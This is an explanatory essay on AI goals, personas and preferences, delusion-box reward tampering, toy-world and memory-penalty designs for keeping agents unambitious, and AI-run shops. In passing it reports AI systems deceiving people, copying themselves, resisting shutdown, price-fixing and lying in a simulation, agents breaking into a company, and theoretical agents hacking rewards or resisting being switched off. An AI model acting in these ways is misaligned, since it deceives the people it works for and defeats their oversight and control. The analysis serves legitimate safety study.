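
*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) tested whether models recognize text as their own. The further a character was from the Assistant in a model's internal activity, the less often the Assistant claimed to have written that character's text (a correlation of −0.88). The paper concludes that if a model has a self, it is the Assistant, even though the same network wrote all of the text.

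### One set of preferences or many?

If a single agent is behind all the characters, it should have fairly stable preferences. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argued that language models develop coherent preferences as they get larger, and that these preferences converge across model families.

The method is to make a model choose between two outcomes, repeat this for many pairs, and use the choices to give each outcome a score, called a utility. An outcome's appeal can vary a little from one choice to the next, so each has an average score μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing A over B is then

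Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. If A averages 1, B averages 0 and the square root is 1, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. The better one set of scores reproduces all the choices, the more coherent the preferences are. Researchers can also use the scores to work out exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life.

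*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the scoring with a median of about 9,100 choices per model and subject area, presenting each pair in both orders. Where the outcomes involved saving people or animals, the scores rose almost perfectly with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. A system that knows 100 is more than 10 could produce this result without caring about anyone. The paper also reports that outcomes the models score highly don't necessarily work as incentives.

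The scores may also depend on the context in which a model is deployed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently from one context to another. It then applied the same test to 50 outcomes involving animals, human lives, money, the wider world, other AIs and the model's own fate, such as whether someone replaces it or edits its values. It argues that context changes preferences that Mazeika's team had treated as stable.

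Forcing a model to choose between two options can create some of the preference it appears to have. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that answers to two-option questions are very sensitive to wording, and cites a study in which models favoured different values once they were no longer limited to two options. Some of the outcomes being compared are also hard to judge. Mazeika's team used 510 outcomes in 30 categories, but *Incoherent Values?* (2026) left out 149 of them because they couldn't reasonably be classified as good or bad. When asked to compare two such outcomes, a model has to pick one even if it has no view about either.

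In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used the scoring method to look for preferences that stay the same when the character changes. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000. Then they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's score from the model's internal activity while it reads the task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

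The formula defines a direction in Gemma's activity. By pushing the activity along this direction for one task and the opposite way for another, the researchers could move the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%. Pushing along a random direction had no effect.

The researchers then told the model to play an evil character. The probe, trained only on the Assistant's choices, scored harmless tasks above harmful ones when the model played the Assistant, but scored harmful tasks higher when it played the evil character. The probe also partly predicted the evil character's choices between other tasks (a correlation of 0.24), even though those choices tended slightly in the opposite direction to the Assistant's. The characters seem to share some of the machinery for rating a task as good, but which tasks are rated as good depends on the character the model is playing.

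Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences shared by every character, which one might expect if a single agent (a "shoggoth") were playing them all. They found no clear sign of any. This is the most direct evidence against a shoggoth so far, but it covers only seven characters and ordinary text tasks. A hidden goal unrelated to those tasks wouldn't have shown up.

### Goals that come from the training task

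Networks can learn to pursue goals without any human text. Programs that started with random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. They play to win because their training rewarded winning. Developers now also use a lot of reward-based training on language models, and Marks and colleagues accept that much more of it could produce goals that don't belong to any persona.

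A model that has practised millions of tasks for a score might come to want the score itself, whether or not it cares about the tasks. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers some form of this reward-seeking the most notable candidate for an unintended AI motive, and says there are already signs of related motives. It adds that such a wish could be easy to satisfy, because developers could give the model a high score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the main motive of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed to be understanding how they were scored.

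Human writing describes many students who work out what the examiner wants instead of learning the subject, so an AI that does the same might also be acting out a persona learned from that writing. But most students want good marks for the sake of something else, such as a job or a parent's approval, and lose interest after the exam. An AI might instead learn to value scores for their own sake, a final goal that is easy to understand but would be odd in a person. It might then keep pursuing scores wherever it found something that looked like a test.

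### Knowing about kindness without being kind

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human text makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but don't think this helps much. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, part of their book's online companion, they point out that a model learns about love, friendship and kindness because doing so helps it predict text. That doesn't mean it will pursue any of them, let alone in the way people mean them.

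They think that human data improves the odds of getting an AI to care about the right things, but nowhere near enough. They compare this to monkeys at typewriters. A million monkeys won't produce the collected works of Shakespeare. Accepting just the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typing errors would make success astronomically more likely, but it still wouldn't happen.

The comparison assumes much of what it is supposed to show. Monkeys type at random, whereas developers correct a model repeatedly, and results on emergent misalignment suggest that a correction can shift a whole human-like character. The reply is also mainly about whether the AI would be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that drives loosely related to human concepts might survive in a superintelligence. An AI with a distorted version of kindness could be very dangerous, but its motives would still come partly from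 people.

### Whether safe motives have to be human

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a long answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. In his summary, they argue that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, that the world such an AI would most like would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world. Carlsmith doubts the first claim and argues that disaster wouldn't follow even if it were true.

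Carlsmith's first doubt is about timing. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to evolution, which favored people who passed on their genes but gave them a taste for sex and sugar instead of a desire to spread genes. Carlsmith replies that evolution couldn't have given early humans that desire directly, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are before developers start to shape its behavior. He accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, but thinks concepts learned this early are more likely to become part of what it wants.

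Many people took the strange behavior of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that AI is hard to control. Carlsmith argues that they should also count the lack of more such incidents as evidence against that view. Fairly simple training has produced assistants that mostly behave well, including in situations their training didn't cover.

Even the bad behavior has usually served goals that people can recognize. Models have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted shutdown. They seemed to do so to remain helpful or harmless, to finish a task, to act out a familiar persona, or perhaps because they had come to value survival or power for its own sake. In one simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize a business's profits, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, as human businesspeople have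 done. Carlsmith hadn't seen a worrying case of an AI turning against people for the sake of a truly strange goal, though he warned that this could change quickly.

The motives may be stranger than they appear in this record. Researchers recognize motives they have concepts for, but could miss any that depend on the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues propose. Carlsmith himself finds it plausible that AI motives are alien. In a talk in December 2025, he read out a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat, which was repeatedly interrupted by phrases such as "they parted disclaim marinade".

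The second half of his answer supposes the motives are alien. He agrees that it would be disastrous to give a superintelligence slightly wrong values and let it reshape the future however it liked. But he thinks no one should build such a system, and that developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as resist shutdown or seize power. Writers on AI safety often call such AIs "corrigible", meaning that people can still correct them.

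A refusal is about an action rather than how the world turns out. An honest person may refuse to lie today even if she knows refusing will lead her to tell five lies next week. Someone trying to minimize the total number of lies would lie today. Similarly, a corrigible AI would reject an action because it involves resisting shutdown, without trying to minimize future resistance.

Carlsmith thinks an AI's refusals can tolerate more error in its concepts than its long-term goals can. He imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some other cases. Two honest people also disagree about a few odd cases, and each can still trust the other in a new situation. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes no person would, yet they correctly label most new photographs of cats. Designing the most cat-like image possible would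 probably require a much more accurate concept of a cat, because pushing any concept to its limit exaggerates its flaws.

To cause a catastrophe, an alien motive has to lead to a dangerous attempt to gain power in a situation the AI actually meets, not just to odd behavior somewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that among many drives, at least one will probably be impossible to satisfy, so the AI will always want more resources. Carlsmith answers that this gives the AI some reason to take over, but its reluctance to do so and the risk of failure might still outweigh that reason. He wants an argument that slightly wrong standards for refusing would lead to catastrophe, and hasn't found one.

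He concedes several difficulties:

- People will want AIs that work towards distant goals, such as making money over ten years. An AI that refuses to lie might find a way to seize power without lying, and blocking that route might only send it to the next one.
- A refusal that carries too little weight will give way when the stakes are high. One that carries too much could make the AI useless, because it would worry constantly about the smallest chance of breaking its rule.
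- An AI might build another AI that lacks its scruples, or come to understand the world so differently that its old idea of lying no longer applies.
- An AI with alien goals might behave well during tests in order to mislead the people testing it. Carlsmith is very worried about this, and his comparison with image classifiers doesn't cover it, because a classifier doesn't try to fool anyone.

The first of these difficulties also weakens the comparison with classifiers. A classifier doesn't choose which photographs it is given, whereas an AI with a distant goal chooses its own actions and may search through thousands of plans for one that its standards fail to rule out. A flaw in those standards that would rarely matter by chance could then matter often. When an audience member raised a similar point at the December talk, Carlsmith agreed that intense search was a reason to worry, but hoped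 it would be less of a problem for refusals than for long-term goals.

He is most optimistic about AIs only somewhat more capable than those of 2025, and hopes they can help people find better methods before anyone builds a superintelligence. If a superintelligence had strange drives, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on it to turn down power.

In the same talk, Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that AIs will be human-like by default, but he didn't find it entirely reassuring. Developers test, retrain and shut down AIs as precautions, many of which would be wrong to apply to a person. A character made from human writing might react to these precautions as a person would.

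## Can an agent have goals that are not about the physical world?

If a model came to value test scores for their own sake, its goal would have no obvious connection to food, forests or people. But a score is also a physical pattern of electric charge in a computer's memory. Whether the model would care about the physical world depends on whether its goal refers to the score it receives, the work that the score is supposed to measure, or a mathematical fact that would hold even if the computer didn't exist.

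The simplest goals concern an agent's own inputs. If o₁, o₂, …, oₜ are the observations that have reached the agent so far, an input goal has the form

u = f(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ),

where u, the utility, measures how well the agent is doing by its own standard. A reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to earn as much reward as possible, has a goal like this. Its f just picks out the reward in the latest observation.

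Other goals concern the outside world. The agent can't see all of the world, so it has to score the states that its model treats as possible:

u = Σ P(z | h) × v(z).

Here h is the history of what the agent has done and observed, z is a possible state of the world, P(z | h) is how probable the agent thinks that state is, and v(z) is how good it would be. Suppose an agent wants a full warehouse and thinks there is an 80% chance the warehouse holds ten crates and a 20% chance it is empty. Its utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

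An abstract-domain goal is about a mathematical object or a defined toy world. If x is the agent's output, the goal has the form

u = g(x),

where g is a fixed rule. For a theorem prover, g(x) could be 1 if x is a valid proof and 0 otherwise. A toy world has a starting state s₀ and a rule F for what happens next, so that s₁ = F(s₀, x₁), s₂ = F(s₁, x₂) and so on, and g scores the final state. Nobody has to run this calculation for g(x) to have a value, just as 7 × 13 was 91 before anyone multiplied them.

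### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an intelligent agent would do if it could choose its own inputs. They imagined a delusion box, a device that sits between the agent and the rest of its environment and can change observations before they reach the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show whatever it likes.

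They considered four agents modelled on AIXI, the idealized agent that Armstrong used in his argument for orthogonality. The agents differ mainly in what they try to maximize.

The reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to produce the highest possible reward, which is 1. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability P, and that without the box it would earn an average reward of r. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, even on the generous assumption that the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

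P > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring.

The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as soon as possible and judges from its observations whether it has succeeded. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box can fake the right observations in three steps and reaching the goal without it would take eight, the agent will use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 2³⁻⁸, or about 3%.

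The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to show something simple and repetitive, because the real environment would sometimes surprise it.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many explanations of its environment as it can. The box runs a program the agent wrote, so the agent learns very little from watching the output. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent would not use the box consistently, and that it is the only one of the four that would behave as its designers intended.

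They call most of these results arguments, not full proofs. The result about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to an ideal version that already knows how its environment works.

Ring and Orseau show why an agent absorbed in false readings might still act on the physical world. They let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and an agent whose code has been replaced can't keep using the box to set its reward to 1. They argue that, in a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent's best strategy is then the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. The reinforcement-learning agent can still watch for danger while using the box, because it only has to fake its reward and can leave its other observations unchanged. The goal-seeking agent generally has to fake everything it sees, so it may first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

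### Ten goods or a reading of 100

Suppose an agent runs a small factory with a sensor that counts finished goods. If it works honestly, the factory makes 10 goods and the sensor reads 10. If it uses a delusion box, the sensor reads 100 even though the factory makes nothing.

| What the goal is about | Honest work | Delusion box | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the highest reading | 10 | 100 | The box |
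| The modelled world: the most goods | 10 | 0 | Honest work |
| An abstract domain: a valid proof of a theorem | 1 | 1 | No preference |

The last row assumes that the agent has a valid proof to output in either case. The rule for checking proofs doesn't include the goods or the reading, so changing them can't change the result. The agent therefore has no reason to use the box or avoid it, but this indifference is weaker than a preference for honest work.

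The agent that wants goods decides whether to use the box with its current model, which predicts a false reading and an empty factory. It therefore expects no goods from using the box, even though it might believe there are 100 once the box is on and it sees a reading of 100. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make the same point about an agent with a device that issues rewards in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act in. If the agent wants high output from the device, it will try to hack it. If the agent instead uses the device to evaluate the expected results of each plan, the plan to hack the device gets a poor evaluation. They credit this second design to Daniel Dewey, who called it an observation-utility maximizer.

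This protection depends on the accuracy of the agent's model. If the agent wrongly gave the box a 15% chance of really making 100 goods, the expected value of using the box would be 15 goods, and the agent would choose it over honest work.

### Telling an agent which things matter

A goal about goods gives the right answer in this example, but someone still has to specify what counts as goods. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) explains why this is difficult. The programmer of a chess agent knows the whole environment in advance and can write a goal in terms of the board and pieces. The physical world is too complicated for a programmer to describe fully, so an agent has to learn its own model of it, and the programmer has to write the goal before that model exists.

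His answer is to write a specification that the agent will later match to something in its learned model. The specification could be a description, a picture or a sound recording. If the goal is worth 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in that model. It might find nothing that matches, or several things that do.

Hibbard gives a small example that is easiest to picture as three lights. At each step, the second light copies what the first just showed, and the third copies what the second just showed. The first comes on if exactly one of the other two was on, except that 1% of the time it does the opposite. The agent can see the first and third lights, and its goal is to match the state of the second, which it can't see. It can also replace what it sees with anything it chooses.

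At first, the agent knows its target only by a description, roughly "the variable that I don't observe". After watching for long enough, it very probably learns the rules and finds that the description fits the second light. By watching the first light, it can always tell what the second will do next. If it stopped looking for 69 steps, there would be about an even chance that the first light had broken the pattern at least once, which would make its guesses unreliable. An agent with this goal needs accurate information, so it avoids deluding itself with false observations.

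Hibbard demonstrates this by example but doesn't prove that it works for agents in general. The demonstration also depends on the 1% of surprises. In a world that followed fixed rules perfectly, an agent with an accurate model could stop observing the world and lose nothing, so it would have no preference between real and false observations.

Finding the part of an AI's model that a goal refers to gets harder as the model gets more complicated. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) compares a self-driving car of the time with an imagined AI that talks to everyone in a society and learns how they influence one another. People mostly designed the car's model, which contained things any passenger could recognize, such as curbs and cyclists. The imagined AI would learn a model too complicated for anyone to understand, so its designers couldn't find the part that meant "customer" or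 "harm".

Locating the right object isn't always enough. Suppose designers succeed in making an agent try to satisfy human preferences. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. The agent might hand it out, because people's preferences would then be easy to satisfy. Hibbard's book suggests judging what happens at one time by the values people hold at another. The values of people who hadn't taken the drug could then count against a future in which everyone had.

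### When the agent's picture of the world changes

A goal can lose its meaning when the agent gets a better model of the world, as in Totschnig's phlogiston example. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world.

His example is an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

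De Blanc proposes translating the new model's states into the old one's. If U scores the states of the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to the old states it most resembles, the agent can score a new state by applying φ and then U.

He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, then discovers that it has five. A computer program searched for translations in both directions between the agent's old and new models of the corridor, looking for those that made the models match as closely as possible on the effects of moving and what the agent would see. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

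The program matched the new middle location to the second and third of the old locations with a probability of about one half each. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the same translation would have given the new middle location about half the value of the second, even though the old goal didn't specify how to value it. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

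Demski and Garrabrant observe that people often adapt easily to changes like this. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still wants a table. They suggest this is because everything people value belongs to a high-level description of the world, one with tables and chairs in it, which stays the same when their theory of physics changes. They leave open what happens to values if the high-level description changes too.

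Input goals avoid the problem because new physics doesn't change which observations an agent can receive. De Blanc still finds them unsatisfactory, since designers care about what an agent does to the world and a reward is only a stand-in for that. Abstract-domain goals avoid the problem because they aren't defined in physical terms. The rules of chess don't mention atoms, for example, so discovering that there are no atoms wouldn't change what counts as checkmate.

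### Designing agents for toy worlds

If goals about the physical world are hard to specify and can lead to dangerous plans, developers could build agents whose goals are about something else. One proposal is to build AIs that try to achieve results only in a toy world.

The proposal starts from two ways to describe the same program. In one, the AI is a physical program that tries to put the computer running the toy world into a certain state. A clever AI of this kind might break into other computers to get more processing power. In the other, the AI and the toy world are both abstract processes, and the AI tries to bring about some result in the toy world defined by its rules. Changing a computer in our world wouldn't change what follows from those rules, so the AI would have no reason to try. The aim is to build AIs that fit the second description.

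An AI like this could still be useful. Engineers could give the toy world materials and physical laws similar to ours, ask for a bridge, and build the result. If the real bridge performed worse than the toy one, they could look for the difference between the two worlds, correct the toy world, and try again. However, the AI would know only the constraints written into the toy world. A human engineer would realize that a bridge shouldn't poison the river or collapse when a parade crosses it, even if the instructions didn't mention either. The AI also couldn't help with problems specific to our world, such as how to stop someone else from building a dangerous AI.

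More worryingly, the design itself could contain an agent. Suppose the AI designs a factory with a control system that works out what kind of world it is in. In the toy world, the control system finds only the factory and runs it well, but in the real world it also finds people to manipulate and computers to break into. The AI's designers could forbid it from including agents in its designs, but they would need a reliable way to recognize one. They could instead require that any agent it designs also care only about the toy world, but nobody has shown how to do this.

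A later post, *Platonism*, uses "platonic" for AIs that either have no goals or have goals only about what to output, in isolation from any world. Such a goal could be to output a proof of a conjecture or the true answer to a question. It could even be to output the symbol that most often came next in some world before the AI existed, because the AI can no longer influence that fact.

A platonic AI would try to output the answer. An AI with a physical goal would try to make sure that the answer ends up in the memory of the computer it runs on. The two might behave identically on easy questions. But if the answer is hard to find, the second AI could do better by gaining resources or influence over the physical world. The post presents platonic goals, rather than physical ones, as something to aim for, but doesn't give a method for training an AI to have them.

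### Why it would not protect its computer

Suppose an AI wants a finished proof to be in its computer's memory. It is sure to succeed unless someone switches it off first, and there is a 20% chance that someone will. Preventing the shutdown would raise its chance of success from 80% to 100%, so it has a reason to resist.

An AI with a purely abstract goal scores each possible output by whether it is a valid proof. A valid proof scores 1 whether or not anyone switches off the computer. Unlike Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, this AI has no stream of rewards to protect.

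One objection is that the AI would still want more processing power to find better outputs. The reply is that the AI should choose as though it were the abstract process, which runs on an idealized computer of fixed size and has no data centre to take over or people to persuade. If the physical program imitates that process accurately, the program won't try to do these things either.

I think this reply shows that such an AI is conceivable, but that its goal would have to be specific. If the goal is that a proof should exist, the AI has nothing to do, because the proof either exists or doesn't. If the goal is to find the proof, finding it is an event in a physical computer, which shutdown would prevent. The platonic AI has to fall between these two, caring which output it chooses but not whether anything physically produces that output.

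*Platonism* runs into this difficulty when it rephrases the goal as trying to be the kind of program that would output the answer. The paper acknowledges that this leads people to ask how a program can try to be a certain kind of program when its code already determines what kind it is. An engineer could avoid the puzzle by writing a simple search that scores outputs with g and prints the best one. It is less clear how to get the same result by training a general-purpose AI, because a training process usually rewards the answers it actually receives.

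### The physical world inside the toy world

The main objection to toy-world designs is that a capable AI might come to model the physical world as it learns to plan in the toy one. It can't work out every consequence of the toy world's rules, so it will run simulations and look for simpler models that predict the results. One model it might find includes both the toy world and the physical computer running it.

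This model is false as a description of the abstract toy world, which doesn't run on anything, but the AI's tests would support it. Suppose the model predicts that a strange sequence of moves will disturb the computer's memory and produce a very high score. The AI tries the moves in a simulation, and the high score appears because the simulation runs on a physical computer. The AI has then learned that its "toy world" includes a machine it can tamper with, and perhaps people who operate it.

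The objection is strongest when the AI learns what the toy world is from the readings it receives. Its goal is then about whatever produces those readings, so it would choose the delusion box for the same reason an agent with an input goal would. But an AI that treated the written rules as the definition of its goal could regard the high score as a hardware fault, and it would know about the computer without caring about it.

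There is a condition for when the false model should lose. Many idealized agents favour simpler models by giving a model that takes L bits to describe a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a model that is 20 bits longer starts with about a millionth of the weight. Let T be the toy world and W the physical world. The claim is that a toy world is safe if and only if

L(T) < L(W + T),

where L is the length of the shortest description, and W + T is a physical world with the toy world running inside it.

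This condition looks easy to satisfy, since adding a universe to a game should make the description longer. For a game such as chess, it almost certainly does, because the rules fit on a few pages, while the larger model has to include the laws of physics and enough information to pick out one computer.

A toy world detailed enough to help engineers might include 10 million bits of measurements about steel, concrete and soil. Suppose the laws of physics took 1 million bits to write down, and locating the computer that stores the toy world took another million. The measurements could then be read from that computer's memory, so the shortest description of the toy world might include a description of the physical world. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that making a toy world more realistic can make it less safe.

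Hardware faults also count against the toy-only model. For example, rapidly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the next row, which the rules of a toy world don't cover. Suppose the toy-only model is 10,000 bits shorter than the physical one. If a simulation runs for a trillion steps, recording when a fault happened takes about 40 bits, so 250 faults that only the physical model can predict would cancel the toy-only model's advantage in length. Engineers can make faults much rarer by detecting and correcting errors, but a capable AI might look for the ones that remain.

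Programs have exploited unexpected physical effects without understanding them. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and tested its designs on real hardware. The algorithm instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The same search in a simulation without radio waves couldn't have found that design.

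Nobody can simply check whether a complicated toy world meets the condition. A short description of the toy world sets an upper limit on the length of its shortest description. But to show that the physical model's shortest description is longer, someone would have to rule out every description of the model up to that length, and there is no general method for doing so.

Programmers could avoid the comparison by building the rules into the AI and not letting it consider other models. Superhuman Go programs can work this way, using fixed rules to search over moves. Critics of toy-world designs reply that in a harder domain, planning directly from the rules would take far too much computation, and searching for better models is a large part of what makes an AI intelligent. Go shows that some difficult tasks can be done without searching for better models, but it provides much less evidence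 about tasks like designing a bridge or a drug.

### Penalizing models of the outside world

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) comes closest to proving that a penalty on complicated models can keep an agent from making plans about the outside world. Its agent, BoMAI, has an input goal and cares only about rewards in the current episode. BoMAI sits in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it tasks and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, so BoMAI has already received all the rewards it cares about by the time its actions can affect the outside world.

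BoMAI could still come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer ends up storing. It might then trick the operator into leaving the room and having someone tamper with the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the evidence as well as the belief that the reward is the number the operator gave. The false model of the toy world creates the same problem.

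Cohen and colleagues discourage such beliefs by penalizing memory instead of description length. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory during an episode gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = ½, a model that needs 20 extra cells to track the outside world starts with about a millionth of the weight of one that doesn't track it. Models can use unlimited memory between episodes, so BoMAI can still learn that the outside world exists, but the penalty favors models that treat that world as frozen during an episode.

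They prove that BoMAI will eventually plan only with models in which it can't raise its rewards by acting on the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model in which BoMAI can raise its rewards this way needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, relies on the same kind of assumption.

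The assumption is plausible, because tracking a room and a city should take more memory than tracking the room alone. But the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that programs scoring above the median on a public leaderboard of simple learning tasks used more memory in larger environments. The result about BoMAI also applies only after it has learned enough, and the algorithm would take far too much computation to run.

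Description length is a particularly weak safeguard for an AI that already knows about the physical world. The condition compares the toy world with a full description of everything around it, as though the AI had to discover physics from scratch. But a language model trained on human writing has already learned about computers, electricity and the people who run data centres, so it might need only one more sentence to describe its toy world as running on a computer. Designers can't count on a human-level AI failing to represent the physical world, so they would have to make sure the AI doesn't value that world.

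## What is the physical world to a system that works only through the internet?

An internet-embedded system is an AI that has no body and whose inputs and actions all pass through networks and software. It receives text, images, sensor readings and responses from other programs. It can send messages, run code, change records, make payments and ask people to do things. Such a system might know a great deal about the physical world but encounter only descriptions of it.

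In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude could search the web, keep notes, change prices and exchange messages with customers. It could also ask Andon Labs staff to restock or inspect the shop for an hourly fee.

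Suppose the fridge runs out of a drink. Claude sees that the stock is 0 and asks for more. Some hours later, it gets a message that the drink has arrived, and the stock becomes 30. Someone has fetched the cans, carried them through the office and stacked them, but Claude learns this only if someone writes it down or sends a picture. To Claude, a person restocking a fridge looks much like a program updating a number, though the person is slower and sometimes asks questions.

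Actions that begin as text can have large physical effects. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. They mention a language model that drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The model could produce the text without any information about the crowd that resulted.

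### Overlooking the world without hostility

A system that can confirm its success from records alone might harm physical things without noticing. For example, a company might ask an AI to reduce its computing bill. The AI finds a server that nobody has logged in to for a year and switches it off. The bill falls, no errors appear, and the AI reports that it has finished. But the server controlled the heating in a greenhouse, and the plants freeze that night.

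The AI might have known a lot about botany and had no wish to harm the plants, but it had no record connecting the server to a greenhouse. If it looked up only facts that seemed likely to change its decision, it might never have searched for one. If its goal was only to see a lower number on the bill, a photograph of the dead plants wouldn't have mattered to it.

A human technician could make the same mistake but would have more chances to avoid it. She might walk past the greenhouse on her way to work, or hear a colleague mention it at lunch. People learn many things about their surroundings without trying, whereas an internet-embedded system gets only what a sensor, a program or a person sends it.

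This is also why the problem is partly fixable. The company could connect a temperature alarm to the AI, or require it to find out what a machine controls before switching it off. The problem is harder to fix when nobody thought to record the effect, or when the report arrives after the AI has moved on to another task.

### Learning about objects from descriptions

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models do not adequately understand the physical world. Children learn how objects behave by watching and handling them, and people rarely write down what everyone learns this way. A model trained on text could therefore miss things that a small child knows.

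The test results are mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, the simulated robot test. Neither model has a body, so the lack of one can't explain the gap. Fable 5.2 also did well on ARC-AGI-3, whose games test a simple kind of learning about causes but leave out weight, friction and most of what makes real objects hard to handle.

A café in Stockholm provides less controlled evidence. In 2026, Andon Labs put an AI agent called Mona in charge of the café, where people do the physical work. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, interviewed people by phone and made the offers itself.

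The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of what went wrong. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with its own sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision.

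When Mona placed the egg order, it may have failed to use knowledge its model already had. Warnings about heating whole eggs in a microwave are common, and a current model would probably repeat them if asked.

The sketch is a different kind of mistake. Mona couldn't work out where the lamp posts were on this street from general knowledge of streets, so someone had to send it a photograph or a plan. An internet-embedded system could understand physics as well as an engineer and still not know which way a particular door opens. LeCun's criticism is about general knowledge, which better training might supply, but training can't supply unrecorded facts about a particular place.

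### Finished online, but not in the shop

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the small café. On some days it bought far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks the likely cause is the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. When an old order no longer fits, the agent forgets placing it.

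This explains the repeated orders without assuming that Mona was indifferent to physical things. But a human manager with an equally bad memory would have seen the boxes of napkins in the storeroom, while Mona had to rely on its records.

Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco through Luna, an agent that uses Claude models. The founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna planned the interior, chose the stock and hired two people. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day but persuaded one of the employees to come in at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

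Later, Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times, puts the shop's losses at $62,000 after four months. In July, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

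In each of these cases, Luna could have finished its part of the exchange while something was still wrong in the shop. When an employee asked for a day off and got a friendly answer, the conversation wouldn't have shown Luna whether customers were left standing outside a locked door unless one of them complained.

Luna may instead have been too lenient. It recommended dismissing another employee only after they had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and the lab had prompted Luna to search its memory for the attendance policy it had written. Anthropic suspects that similar leniency in Project Vend came from training Claude to be helpful. A manager that can't refuse requests would approve the time off even if it could see the locked door. Sending Luna live pictures of the entrance would help distinguish the two explanations, because a manager that was only inattentive should then behave differently.

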